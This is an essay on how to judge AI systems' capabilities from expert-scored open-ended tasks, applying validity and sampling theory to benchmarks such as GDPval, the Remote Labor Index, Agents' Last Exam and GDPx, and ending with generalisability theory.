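# Judging what an AI system can do from a sample of open-ended tasks scored by expert panels

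## What a judged sample of work is meant to show

A performance assessment is a test in which the test taker does realistic tasks and judges score the work. In a driving test, for example, the candidate drives while an examiner watches. In *Psychometric Considerations for the Next Generation of Performance Assessment*, Davey, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) apply the term to any activity in which people, alone or in groups, must produce or perform something in response to a complex task, usually of a kind that exists outside the test. Essays, laboratory investigations, portfolios and computer simulations all qualify, but a multiple-choice paper by itself does not.

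Medical schools examine their students by scoring a sample of their work. Each student goes through a series of rooms, called stations, and spends perhaps ten minutes in each. In one room the student takes a history from an actor who describes chest pain; in the next the student explains a new drug to a worried parent. An examiner in each room marks what the student does. The school uses these marks to judge how the student will treat patients outside the exam.

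Researchers now give the same sort of test to language models, which are programs that have learned to write from very large amounts of text. Suppose a tester gives a model the papers of a client who runs a business from home, and asks for a memo on whether the client can deduct part of her rent. Three accountants grade the memo. The tester repeats this with other clients and questions, then averages the grades. Someone will soon take the average as a measure of how well the model does tax work.

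The memo is a deliverable, the finished piece of work that a client or manager would receive. The accountants are the panel, and each one is a rater. They may give the memo one overall verdict (holistic scoring), score it against a written list of criteria (a rubric), or choose the better of two memos, one of which may be by a human accountant (pairwise comparison). A benchmark is a set of such tasks, with a fixed way of scoring, that researchers use to compare models. Many benchmarks now test agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a browser or a spreadsheet program, taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. Whether or not the model works as an agent, the benchmark tests a system, meaning the model together with its prompt, tools and settings, and a different prompt can produce a different memo.

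The target domain is the whole body of work that the reader of a score wants to draw a conclusion about, such as tax work. The tasks are drawn from a narrower source, called the sampling frame, which might be one firm's old client files. The question is when a panel's verdict on a few pieces of work justifies a claim about the target domain, and where that reasoning fails if the test taker is a language model or an agent.

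### Scoring, generalisation and extrapolation

In *Validating Measures of Performance* (1999), Michael Kane, Terence Crooks and Allan Cohen, specialists in educational measurement, divided the interpretation of a performance score into three inferences. Scoring leads from the memo to a mark, assuming that the mark reflects what matters about the memo. Generalisation leads from the marks on the sampled tasks to the expected mark on all tasks of the same kind, under the same test conditions. Extrapolation leads from that expected mark to performance in real work. Teachers of the health professions have adopted the scheme, including Thompson, Moss and Applegate (2014), who apply it to students learning to treat sports injuries in *Using Performance Assessments to Determine Competence in Clinical Athletic Training Education*. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide for medical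 educators, includes a fourth inference, implications, which leads from the score to a decision about the person.

Each of the three inferences can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the accountants are short of time and reward a clear layout and a confident tone. The memo cites a real section of the tax code but misreads it, and nobody looks the section up. The tasks may still be a fair sample, and the office may set its own work exactly as the test did. The system would then earn the same high marks on the next hundred memos and produce the same well-presented but mistaken memos at work. Only the scoring has failed, but the average score now reflects layout and tone rather than accuracy.

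Generalisation can fail even when the scoring is accurate. Suppose the accountants check every citation and mark without error, but the test has only four memos, and three happen to concern home offices. The system handles home offices well and does badly on inheritances, foreign income and depreciation. The cabinet of files gives a fair picture of the office's work, but if the tester had pulled four other files from it, the average would have been far lower.

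Extrapolation can fail even if the system is tested on two hundred memos covering the full range of topics, again with faultless marking, so that another two hundred would produce nearly the same average. Every file in this test is complete because the task writers wanted each question to have an answer. But real clients may forget to mention a flat they let out. A good accountant notices the gap and telephones the client, and the test did not require the system to do either.

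A larger test would have helped with the home offices and would do nothing about the forgotten flat. Crooks, Kane and Cohen (1996), in *Threats to the Valid Use of Assessments*, explain why. A tester can treat the tasks in a test as a random sample from the domain of similar tasks, but they are often a systematically biased sample from the target domain, which contains whole categories of task, or of working conditions, that the test leaves out. A line of arithmetic makes the same point. Let S be the average mark that the panel gave and W the average that the sampled work deserved. Let E be the average that the system would deserve over all tasks of the same kind under test conditions, and T the average that it would deserve in the target domain. Then

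S − T = (S − W) + (W − E) + (E − T)

where the brackets hold the errors of scoring, generalisation and extrapolation, in that order. More tasks tend to shrink W − E, since good and bad luck in the draw average out, and leave E − T as it was. They shrink S − W only in so far as the raters' mistakes are haphazard: if all the accountants like the same confident tone, a thousand memos will not remove the error. The brackets can also cancel, so that a harsh panel and an easy set of tasks yield a number that is right by accident. And the equation presupposes that a piece of work has a deserved mark, which is doubtful for some professional work. Thompson and colleagues point out that experts within a single profession handle the same situation in different ways.

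Repairs to one inference can damage another. A tester who wants raters to agree may restrict the rubric to points that are easy to mark alike and so, as Crooks and colleagues warn, drop qualities that only professional judgement can assess. Fixing the time limit, format and instructions gives steadier scores, but those scores describe a narrower domain, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about the target domain. Crooks and colleagues liken the whole argument to a chain. Their version has eight links, from how the tester administers the tasks to the effects of the test on people, and they see no gain in strengthening the other links while the weakest stays weak. That is slightly too strict, since in the sum above a reduction in any bracket usually helps. Giving priority to the weakest link still seems right, because researchers are tempted to work on the links they can put numbers on,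 and agreement between accountants is much easier to compute than how closely a test resembles work in an office.

The same authors also warn that saying a student performed very well on a series of laboratory reports describes a result, while calling the student "good at science" attributes an ability and needs separate evidence. In the same way, saying "the model can do tax work" needs evidence beyond the high marks its memos earned.

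### The case for the method, and its price

Multiple-choice tests are much cheaper than performance assessments, so the case for performance assessment has to be that multiple-choice tests leave too much to assume. Suppose a language model picks the right answer to 90 of 100 tax questions. Anyone who concludes that it could write the memo must also assume that it would find the question in a pile of papers, pick out the relevant facts, look up the law and explain the answer to a client who isn't an accountant. In the memo test, the panel sees whether it did. Shavelson (2010), in *On the measurement of competency*, traces this argument to the psychologist David McClelland, who argued in 1973 that the way to find out how well people drive is to have them drive, and that life outside tests seldom presents a problem with a list of possible answers. The usual alternative is to split a job into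 component abilities, test each one and add up the scores. Shavelson thinks the total misses something, because people combine their abilities differently as a task unfolds.

McClelland also did not consider coaching for a test to be cheating, because a person who practises for the driving test learns to drive. The argument is persuasive as long as practising the test's tasks also improves performance on the rest of the job.

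A task that resembles real work requires fewer assumptions, but it still requires some. Thompson and colleagues give the example of the Ottawa ankle rules, which are used to decide whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray. An examiner with a checklist can confirm that a student presses on the correct bones. That is good evidence that the student can carry out the rules, but Thompson and colleagues do not accept it as evidence of general competence.

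The main drawback of open-ended tasks is the time they take. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, describe a Californian science test of 1989–90 in which pupils moved between five stations at intervals of about fifteen minutes, so five tasks took about an hour and a quarter. In the same time, pupils could answer 150 multiple-choice questions at half a minute each. Having so few tasks matters because, as Davey and colleagues note, some test takers do well on one task and others on another, so a score can depend heavily on which tasks are included.

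Scoring also takes more time. If three accountants each spend an hour on each of forty memos, the panel needs 120 hours to score one system and another 120 for the next. Test takers remember a long, realistic task better than a short question, so testers have to keep replacing old tasks with new ones. Davey and colleagues report that writing a new task equivalent to an old one has proved very difficult.

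### From essays to AI benchmarks

Essay examinations are among the oldest tests of this kind. Candidates for the Chinese civil service were writing compositions for examiners many centuries ago. In the United States, multiple-choice tests, which a machine can mark, replaced many of them during the twentieth century. Employers and armies kept using hands-on tests, which Messick (1994), in *Standards of Validity and the Validity of Standards in Performance Assessment*, calls a long-standing staple of industry and the military. The US armed forces had defended their recruiting budgets by showing that recruits with high aptitude scores got good grades in training. According to Shavelson, Congress asked whether job performance was the proper measure. In a major effort in the 1980s, all four services then tested enlisted personnel on samples of their actual duties. The National Research Council's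 *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) lists other uses for such measures, including feedback to individuals and decisions on training, promotion and pay. In medicine, Ronald Harden and colleagues described a circuit of clinical stations in 1975, and medical schools in many countries adopted it.

American schools followed around 1990. *Complex, Performance-Based Assessment*, a paper from those years, describes a strong push for open-ended problems, essays, hands-on science and portfolios. Advocates called these "authentic" because the tasks were worth doing in their own right. According to Shavelson and colleagues, reformers hoped that tests of more demanding thinking would change what teachers taught. California, Connecticut, Maryland and Vermont all experimented with such assessments. In studies from the same period, pupils worked out which paper towel soaked up the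 most water, or used wires and bulbs to find out what was inside a sealed box. In AI research, most benchmarks for language models had answers that a program could check. Large benchmarks in which people judge professional deliverables, such as OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, became prominent only in 2025.

### The OECD's trial with occupational examinations

A few years before those benchmarks, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, tried using human professional examinations to assess AI. Mila Staneva's chapter in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) describes 13 practical tasks from six occupations. According to the OECD's summary, the tasks came from final examinations in German vocational training and from certification and licensing examinations in the United States. Such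 examinations are attractive because the bodies that license nurses or certify technicians have already matched them to occupations, and they come with standard criteria for a good performance.

In July 2022 twelve experts rated AI on these tasks without seeing any AI output. They read each task and estimated how well the AI and robotics of the day could carry it out. Margarita Kalamova, who reports the results, writes that the experts first answered an online survey and a week later met online for three hours. At the meeting they saw how the group had rated the tasks and discussed those on which they disagreed.

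These ratings are therefore predictions of what AI could do. The trial was not a performance assessment like the tax memo example with its three accountants, because there was no work to score. An expert who rates AI on a nursing task has to imagine the system, its tools and the care it would give, and two experts may well imagine different things. This was harder because the trial took place four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An advantage of the approach is that experts can also give an opinion on physical work, for which a real test would need a robot and a ward.

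The OECD concluded that expert judgement was not enough. In the foreword to its report, it says that experts had trouble reaching consensus, particularly in novel areas, and that the next phase would combine their judgement with direct measures of AI. That work led to a set of AI Capability Indicators, which the OECD issued in beta with ratings from November 2024. A later measure, described on the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project page, compares the indicators with each occupation's requirements across nine cognitive, social and physical domains. It treats a small gap as a sign that the occupation is more exposed to AI. Because this measure compares two profiles of abilities, it too involves no panel marking a finished piece of the occupation's work.

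## Defining the capability and choosing the tasks

Testers have to decide what belongs to a job before they can sample tasks from it. The experts in the OECD's trial could rely on licensing bodies, which had already turned nursing and other occupations into tasks. A tester who starts with a phrase such as "tax work" must decide whether it covers everything that clients pay tax accountants to do, only what accountants write, or only the returns of private individuals. Watching accountants at work will not settle this. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), whose first volume covers the armed forces' tests of the 1980s for the National Research Council, points out that a job is "not a fact of nature". Analysts who filmed a worker's every action for several weeks might still miss a critical task that comes up only in a crisis, and the film would not show how a mechanic reasons about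 a fault.

### From a name to a list of tasks

The National Research Council describes four steps that the military services took to turn a job into a test. First, analysts listed everything that people in the job do. The Air Force's questionnaire for jet engine mechanics, for example, had 559 items about tasks. Second, they cut the list down to the essential job by removing duplicates, tasks that new technology was making obsolete, and tasks performed at only a few sites. Third, they removed tasks that they could not test safely or at a reasonable cost. Finally, they took a sample of the remaining tasks and turned it into test items.

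A tester of AI can follow the same route. Suppose the target domain is all the work that tax accountants do for private clients in the United States, and the tester uses one firm's closed files as the sampling frame. The tester removes files whose personal details can't be disguised and files that require a login to the tax authority's website. The tester then draws forty of the remaining files and compares them with a list of the firm's services to see whether any service, such as advice on inheritances, is missing. Each step can make the tasks less representative of the domain, and careful work later does not correct this. For example, if the firm gives its most delicate advice by telephone and keeps no notes, that advice will be missing from the sample however the files are drawn.

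The damage that an exclusion does depends on how much work it removes and on how differently the system performs there. Let x be the share of the target domain that the test leaves out. As before, E is the average that the system would deserve on the kind of work that the test includes, and T the average for the whole target domain. Let O be the average for the work left out. If test conditions make no difference of their own, then T = (1 − x)E + xO, and so

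E − T = x(E − O)

When a tester leaves out part of the domain, the result is distorted if the system does better or worse on that part than on the rest. If the difference is large, omitting even a tenth of the domain can ruin the result, though omitting half is harmless when the system does equally well on both halves.

The armed forces made exclusions of both kinds. A mechanic may have to wire down 20 or 30 screws in a maintenance job, but the test can include just one, since a person who can wire one screw can wire the rest. But a grenade launcher test that covers everything except hitting a target doesn't show whether a person can hit one. The National Research Council accepts that some such exclusions are necessary, but it wants test developers to document them and to caution users about how to interpret the score.

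### Random, stratified and purposive samples

In a random sample, every task in the frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection, so the tester can calculate a margin of error for an estimate about the whole frame. If forty tax files drawn at random from a large cabinet average 7 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2/√40, or about 0.3. The average over the whole cabinet then probably lies between 6.4 and 7.6. This margin doesn't apply to tax work outside the cabinet.

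A stratified random sample guards against an unlucky draw. The tester first divides the frame into groups, called strata, such as home offices, inheritances and foreign income, and then draws at random within each, so every stratum is represented. To get an average for the whole frame, the tester multiplies each stratum's average by that stratum's share of the work and adds the results. This last step is easy to forget. A plain average over ten files from each of four topics gives the topics equal weight, even if some are more common than others.

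In a purposive sample, experts pick the tasks that they consider important or typical. According to the National Research Council, a military job could contain up to 800 tasks, and examiners could test only 15 to 30 of them in the six to eight hours available. A random sample that small might miss the core of the job, and policymakers would reject a test that did not look like the job. But experts may choose the tasks they supervised most recently, and panels in the Army and the Navy disagreed substantially about which tasks were critical. Any conclusion about tasks outside a purposive sample depends on trust in the experts' choice, and no margin of error can be calculated for it. The Council's committee preferred stratified random sampling, in which experts define groups of tasks and tasks are drawn at random from each group, but the services other than the Marine Corps mostly used purposive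 samples.

The committee therefore checked a purposive sample against its domain by testing whether a random draw could plausibly have produced a sample with the same average features. The Navy had ratings for all 124 tasks in the radioman's job, and for a purposive sample of 22 of them. Average importance for the mission was 3.42 across the whole job and 3.54 in the sample. The standard error is the domain's standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, 0.56/√22 or 0.12, so the sample's average is one standard error from the domain's, a gap that chance could easily produce. The difference in how common the tasks were was much larger. On average, 36% of radiomen had performed a given task in the domain, against 60% for the tasks in the sample. With a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, that gap is about five standard errors, and the committee allows only two. The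 sample was representative in importance, but it strongly favoured tasks that most radiomen do, so a score on it would reveal little about how they handle unusual ones.

This check requires a list of every task in the domain, with ratings for each. Builders of AI benchmarks seldom have such a list, although the US government publishes something close to it.

### GDPval and its coverage of the job catalogue

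*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used official statistics to choose occupations. The OpenAI team took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and looked in each for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, lists the tasks in each job, and the team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to classify every task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, with each task weighted by frequency, importance and relevance. This produced 44 occupations, one fewer than five per sector would give, whose members earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

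Another team could repeat the procedure up to this point and get much the same list. The tasks, however, came from professionals OpenAI recruited, who based them on their own work. They had at least four years of experience (14 on average), and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the expert produced. The experts matched their requests to O*NET's tasks to spread them across the occupation. A model flagged possible faults, such as a task that seemed to take only five minutes, and at least three human reviewers checked each task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation, as the open set.

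In sampling terms, the occupations are strata and the tasks within each are chosen purposively. The 30 tasks for lawyers are not a random sample of everything lawyers do, so their results give no margin of error for legal work as a whole. The benchmark's name can also mislead, because GDP determines only which sectors are included. A plain average over the tasks gives every occupation the same weight, however much it contributes to GDP.

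Patwardhan and colleagues measured the open set's coverage of O*NET at three levels. The set's tasks involve 25 of O*NET's 35 skills (71.4%), 26 of its 41 work activities (63.4%) and 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks (14.15%). The 1,470 tasks average about 33 for each of the 44 occupations, so the total appears to exclude the tasks of the hundreds of other occupations in O*NET.

The three percentages differ so much because the units differ in size. Skills in O*NET are broad, such as writing and critical thinking, and a single legal memo may require half a dozen of them. The 71.4% figure therefore supports the claim that the open set uses most of the listed skills at least once, but it is no evidence that a system that writes well for lawyers also writes well for nurses. Work activities are almost as broad (getting information is one), so the 63.4% figure supports a similar claim about them. O*NET's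 tasks are much more specific, since each describes a particular duty within an occupation, and about six in seven of them have no example in the open set. This last figure is the most relevant to any claim that a system can do the work of these occupations.

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) make the related complaint that even O*NET's most detailed list of activities includes items as broad as "Retrieve information from electronic sources". Almost any test of computer work would cover that item, so covering it shows very little.

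A test that covers a small share of duties can still support conclusions about the rest if the duties are chosen at random, just as polls work by questioning a tiny, random fraction of voters. A random 208 of the 1,470 duties would be a respectable sample. But experts picked the tasks, so any conclusion about the other 1,262 duties requires a judgement that they resemble the ones in the test. Complete coverage wouldn't be enough either, since a test could include one easy example of every duty.

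OpenAI also asked experts in each occupation to rate how representative each task was, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.50 in the open set and 4.43 in the full set. These ratings are good evidence that the tasks are not contrived, but they don't show how well the set covers an occupation, because experts rate tasks one at a time. If all five tasks for tax accountants were memos about home offices, each might deserve a 5, and the set would still contain nothing on inheritances. Preferring typical tasks can even reduce coverage. An accountant rarely has to tell a client that the books suggest fraud, so a reviewer might rate that task low, although a firm would very much want to know how a system handles it. The ratings are also not fully independent of how OpenAI built the set, because its reviewers came mainly from the pool of task writers and sent tasks back for revision until they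 were satisfied.

GDPval leaves out physical work and any task that requires extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. Its requests also supply the full context, which workers often have to find for themselves. These choices probably raise the scores. GPT-5 did worse on shortened requests that averaged 42% of the original length. Screening out very simple tasks probably lowers the scores, because models did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours.

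### The Remote Labor Index and its exclusions

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, starts from jobs that freelancers have already done. Upwork, an online marketplace for hiring freelancers, sorts work into 64 categories, and Mazeika and colleagues kept the 43 they considered suitable (their appendix gives 45). They posted a job in each of these categories and bought samples of past work from the freelancers they hired, paying an average of $41 per sample. They collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers. Fewer than half passed the checks: 207 from the eligible categories, and seven that were custom commissions or came from categories Upwork does not list. The team added 33 pieces of work found online, with their makers' permission. These counts add up to 247, but the final set has 240 projects, which fall into 23 of the 64 categories.

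Past jobs are an attractive source of tasks because nobody invented them for a test. Usually a client paid for the result, so there is a real brief and a real price. But the sampling frame is much narrower than all the jobs on Upwork, because it includes only work that the freelancers who answered the advertisements had kept, had the right to sell and chose to offer. Nobody knows how likely a given job was to be included. Freelancers presumably offered work they were proud of, which would lower AI agents' scores, because an agent passes only if the panel judges its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

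The index's main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the agent passes. In the first results, from 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%. The table lists the work excluded by the rules for choosing categories, and whether each exclusion could make the automation rate too high or too low as a measure of freelance work. Most of the exclusions were made for practical reasons, and the listed effects are judgements that better evidence could overturn.

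| Work left out | Example | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Physical labour | Local photography | Too high for freelance work as a whole; none if the claim concerns only remote work |
| Open-ended contractor roles | Long-term work without a fixed end product | Probably too high, unless the role is a string of short routine jobs |
| Work that requires a team | Project management | Probably too high |
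| Work that requires contact with the client | Tutoring | Unclear: too high if agents deal badly with people, too low if conversation is a strength |
| Work on a client's live services | Testing a client's website | Unclear |
| Scraping websites that forbid it or have little traffic | Bulk data collection | Probably too low, since data retrieval was among the agents' few successes |
| Work whose results take time to judge | Improving a site's rank in search engines | Unclear |
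| Writing | Articles, advertising copy | Too low, since the team dropped it because AI could already do much of it |
| Most legal work, because of personal data | Immigration law | Perhaps too low, since the work is mostly text |
| Work that the team's web platform cannot display | Desktop applications, back-end code | Probably too low, since agents are comparatively good at code |

Mazeika and colleagues warn that an agent with a score of 100% might still do worse than people on the work that the index omits. That is true, but when scores are near zero, the more pressing risk is that the index understates what agents can do across the whole domain, because leaving out even a modest share of the work can change a low score considerably. Suppose, using invented figures, that the omitted writing work makes up a tenth of the domain and the best agent would pass on half of it. The automation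 rate for the whole domain would then be 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 50%, or 7.25%, nearly three times the published 2.5%.

The team compared its projects with the freelance market. The comparison is fairly convincing for job length, since the projects took people 28.9 hours on average, about the same as 275 jobs completed by a random sample of 60 Upwork freelancers. As with the Navy's radiomen, a match on one feature doesn't establish a match on others. The evidence is weaker for the kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues argue that software, research and writing make up far less of real freelance work than of earlier benchmarks. But they estimated the market's makeup by classifying the names of Upwork's categories, so a category with few jobs counts as much as one with many. They note that actual jobs lean more towards software than the categories do.

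### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark led from the University of California, Berkeley, combines a catalogue of jobs with real past projects. The team used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to pick out the occupations in O*NET's 1,016 entries whose valuable work happens on a computer. They merged variants to get 117 occupation codes, grouped these into 51 fields according to what the work produces, and added four fields for newer kinds of work that the official classification lacks. Experts then uploaded projects that had taken them days or weeks. Including commissioned tasks, the collection had 1,490 task instances in June 2026, of which 150 were public and 323 were still awaiting final checks.

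All 55 fields have at least one task because the team drew up the list of fields and then recruited experts to fill it. Sun and colleagues also used a language model to map other benchmarks onto their list, and found that GDPval covers 16 of the 55 fields and the Remote Labor Index covers 14. GDPval's coverage is thus 71%, 63%, 14% or 29%, depending on which list is the denominator. None of these is the true figure, and a coverage percentage means almost nothing without its list. The list of 55 already excludes every occupation that the model classified as not digital enough.

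The most consequential exclusion in this design is of tasks without a checkable result, which Sun and colleagues turned away because they wanted computer scripts to do most of the marking. They give designing a role-playing game with monsters as an example of an unsuitable task, whereas reproducing an existing game is suitable because a script can compare the copy with the original. But designing a game and copying one are different skills, and a client who hires a game designer usually wants the former. The rule removes much of the open-ended work that testers need expert panels to score. It is hard to say whether this makes the scores too high or too low, since an exact copy can be harder to produce than an acceptable original.

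### GDPx and the choice of a different domain

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, argue that it is a mistake to try to represent the economy by building a general benchmark on shares of GDP or on O*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the most capable models earn back their cost many times over, so they think anyone who tracks the best models should test them where they will matter most. Their benchmark, released in November 2026, covers eleven domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law and software engineering. It deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance.

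This point has some merit. GDP measures the value of current output, which may be a poor guide to where companies will use AI. An average over 44 occupations can also hide a large advance in one of them, and results from property management are noise to someone who wants to know whether AI is about to transform chip design.

GDPx covers a different domain from GDPval, so it is not a better sample of the same one. GDPval concerns the computer-based work of large, well-paid occupations, while GDPx concerns hard problems in fields that SemiAnalysis expects to be lucrative. Both are reasonable things to measure, but a low score on GDPx does not correct a high score on GDPval, since a system may be poor at designing chips and good at handling insurance claims. Kan and colleagues are therefore wrong to also present GDPx as a measure of "general agentic capabilities", which would include handling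 insurance claims. Their choice of domain also depends on a forecast. If the revenue comes from other fields, the benchmark will have measured the wrong ones, however good its tasks are. Expected revenue cannot have been the only criterion, because the list includes research on aligning AI, which is hardly a large market.

GDPx has no sampling frame in the usual sense within its domains. According to SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* website, the 206 tasks come from 14 specialist companies. Three supply chip design and two supply materials science, which leaves one for each of the other nine domains. One company's idea of legal work, for example, determines what the law tasks cover.

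Some models come with safety filters that block certain requests, and Kan and colleagues report that these filters lowered the overall scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Whether such scores are fair depends on which capability the tester wants to measure, a question the other benchmarks mostly avoid. A refusal is a failure for a company that wants to buy a cybersecurity tool, but it is missing data if the tester wants to know what the underlying model could do without the filter.

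### Choosing tasks because models fail them

Kan and colleagues wanted difficult tasks, and they discuss the expertise needed to write ones that the best models solve less than 20% of the time. The top score on GDPx at its release, 12.0 for Claude Opus 5.5, is therefore roughly what they intended. Nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks, but because the tasks were meant to be difficult, these scores don't show that the models can do no financial or legal work.

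A test made up only of tasks that a system got wrong can understate what systems can do and exaggerate how much they improve. In a hypothetical tax office with 1,000 files, a system handles 700 well. A tester who wants a demanding test runs the system on all the files and keeps the 300 that it got wrong. The system scores zero on this test, although it can do 70% of the office's work. A year later, a better system handles 690 of the 700 discarded files and 180 of the 300 that the tester kept. It scores 60% on the test, although it can do 87% of the work. The test therefore shows an improvement of 60 percentage points, when the share of the work that the systems can do has risen by 17.

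Keeping only the files that the first system failed also distorts comparisons between systems. Suppose a rival also handles 700 of the 1,000 files, but its failures are unrelated to the first system's. It would get about 210 of the 300 remaining files right and score 70%, while the first system, which is equally capable, would score zero. A language model may also answer the same request well one day and badly the next, so some of the files it failed are ones it usually gets right. If the tester runs the same system again, its score will rise even though the system hasn't improved.

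There is still good reason to include hard tasks. A task that every system solves cannot show which one is better, and a benchmark full of such tasks is soon useless for tracking progress. The armed forces' researchers faced a similar choice. The National Research Council explains that some of them favoured moderately difficult tasks, which spread out the scores and so helped to show whether aptitude tests predicted performance. The committee instead wanted to measure the level of competence a person had reached, which requires tasks that represent the job. Similarly, hard tasks can help to rank AI systems, provided that the tester did not choose them because one of those systems had failed them, but they cannot show what share of a job a system can do.

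Agents' Last Exam reports results for three groups of public tasks, and they show how much the choice of tasks affects the score. One group contains tasks that current agents can partly complete, another includes at least one task from each of the 55 fields, and the last contains the hardest tasks, most of which agents fail. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 fully passed 38.1% of the tasks in the easiest group, 22.7% in the group that spans the fields, and none in the hardest. The 22.7% figure is the best guide to performance across the breadth of professional computer work, although nobody drew those tasks at random either. In their summary, Sun and colleagues instead report that agents on average pass fewer than 1% of the hardest tasks. That result shows how much room for improvement remains, but it reflects how the team formed the group at least as much as what agents can do.

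A tester can use a hard test and still estimate performance on the whole domain by keeping a record of the discarded tasks and trying each new system on a sample of them. In the tax office, the better system scores 60% on the 30% of files the tester kept and about 98.6% on the 70% discarded. Weighting the two results by those shares gives the correct figure, 87%. This correction is partly possible for the Remote Labor Index, because Mazeika and colleagues did not drop individual projects for being solvable by models, and they name the writing categories they left out. Someone who knew those categories' share of the freelance market and tested agents on a sample of writing jobs could add writing to the estimate.

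## How many tasks are enough

A well-chosen set of tasks can still be too small. Forty tax files gave a margin of error of 0.6 points either way, which is small enough to distinguish a good test taker from a poor one but too large to show which of two similar ones is better. The number of tasks a tester needs depends on what the scores are for and how much each test taker's performance varies between tasks.

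Generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a statistical method for working out how many tasks are enough. Its predecessor, classical test theory, treats every score as a true score plus a single error. Brennan, in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, explains that the newer theory separates the error by source. A tester can then see whether adding tasks or adding raters would reduce error more.

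### A score as a sum of effects

Suppose an accountancy firm asks all its trainees to write the same set of tax memos, and the same accountants mark every memo out of 10. Each mark is then a sum of eight parts:

X = μ + p + t + r + pt + pr + tr + ptr,e

Here μ is the average of all marks, p (for person) is how much better this trainee is than average, t is how much easier this task is than average, and r is how much more lenient this rater is than average. The pairs of letters are interactions: pt is the trainee's particular strength or weakness on this task, pr is the rater's particular taste for this trainee's work, and tr is the rater's particular leniency on this task. The last part, ptr,e, is whatever remains, including chance.

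For example, suppose the average mark is 6. A trainee who is a full point better than average writes a memo about an inheritance, a topic that lowers everyone's mark by half a point. The rater is lenient and adds 0.2. This trainee knows little about inheritances and loses another 1.5. The rater likes the trainee's style (adding 0.1), is as strict on inheritances as on other topics (adding 0), and is in a good mood (adding 0.2). The mark comes to 5.5, so anyone who saw only that memo would take an above-average trainee for a below-average one.

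If every trainee does every task and every rater marks everything, analysis of variance, a standard technique, can estimate how much each part varies, even though nobody can split a single mark into these parts. The estimates are called variance components and are written var(p), var(pt) and so on. The tester wants to measure var(p), the differences between trainees, and the other components are a nuisance.

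If the firm only wants to rank its trainees, the relative generalisability coefficient is

var(p) / [var(p) + var(pt)/nt + var(pr)/nr + var(ptr,e)/(nt·nr)]

where nt is the number of tasks and nr the number of raters who mark each one. The parts t, r and tr are missing because all the trainees face the same tasks and the same raters, so a hard task or a strict rater lowers everyone's marks equally.

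Differences in task difficulty and rater severity matter if the firm wants to know how good a trainee is in absolute terms, for example whether he has reached a pass mark. A trainee who happened to get easy tasks would look better than he is. The absolute coefficient therefore adds var(t)/nt + var(r)/nr + var(tr)/(nt·nr) to the denominator, so it is never higher than the relative coefficient.

This example uses invented components of 0.30 for trainees, 0.50 for the trainee-by-task interaction, 0.02 for the trainee-by-rater interaction and 0.18 for the remainder. They are close to some real figures given below. The table gives the relative coefficient for four designs.

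| Design | Error from tasks | Error from raters | Remaining error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1 rater | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.30 |
| 5 tasks, 3 raters each | 0.100 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.72 |
| 5 tasks, unlimited raters | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 15 tasks, 1 rater each | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.82 |

Five tasks with three raters and fifteen tasks with one rater both take fifteen ratings per trainee, but the fifteen tasks give a clearly better ranking. With five tasks, the coefficient could not rise above 0.75 however many accountants rated the memos, because more ratings of the same five memos don't show how the trainee would have done on other tasks. However, the fifteen-task design requires writing ten more tasks, and each trainee must spend three times as long on the test.

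Testers conventionally aim for a reliability coefficient of 0.80 when a decision about a person depends on the score. If scores follow a normal distribution, a test with that coefficient puts two randomly chosen trainees in the right order about 85% of the time. At 0.30 the figure is 68%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Two ways to misread reliability figures

Testers often report only how closely two raters' marks for the same task correlate. For one memo, Brennan shows that this correlation is roughly

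[var(p) + var(pt)] / [var(p) + var(pt) + var(pr) + var(ptr,e)]

which comes to 0.80 with the invented components. The coefficient for one memo and one rater is 0.30. The correlation is so much higher because it counts the trainee-by-task interaction as a real difference between trainees. In a sense it is one, since the memo about the inheritance really was poor and both accountants could see that. But they would be wrong to conclude that the trainee is poor at tax work.

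The same thing happens with other sources of error. Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, invents an example in which four observers time five soldiers as they load a revolver, clear a stoppage and unload it. The soldiers do this on two occasions at each of two test stations. The correlation between the two occasions is 0.97, and the average correlation between the three tasks is 0.99. Both are very high, but the observers disagree about which soldiers are fast, and the gaps between soldiers change from one occasion to the other. So the relative coefficient for a single time, taken by one observer on one occasion, is only 0.41.

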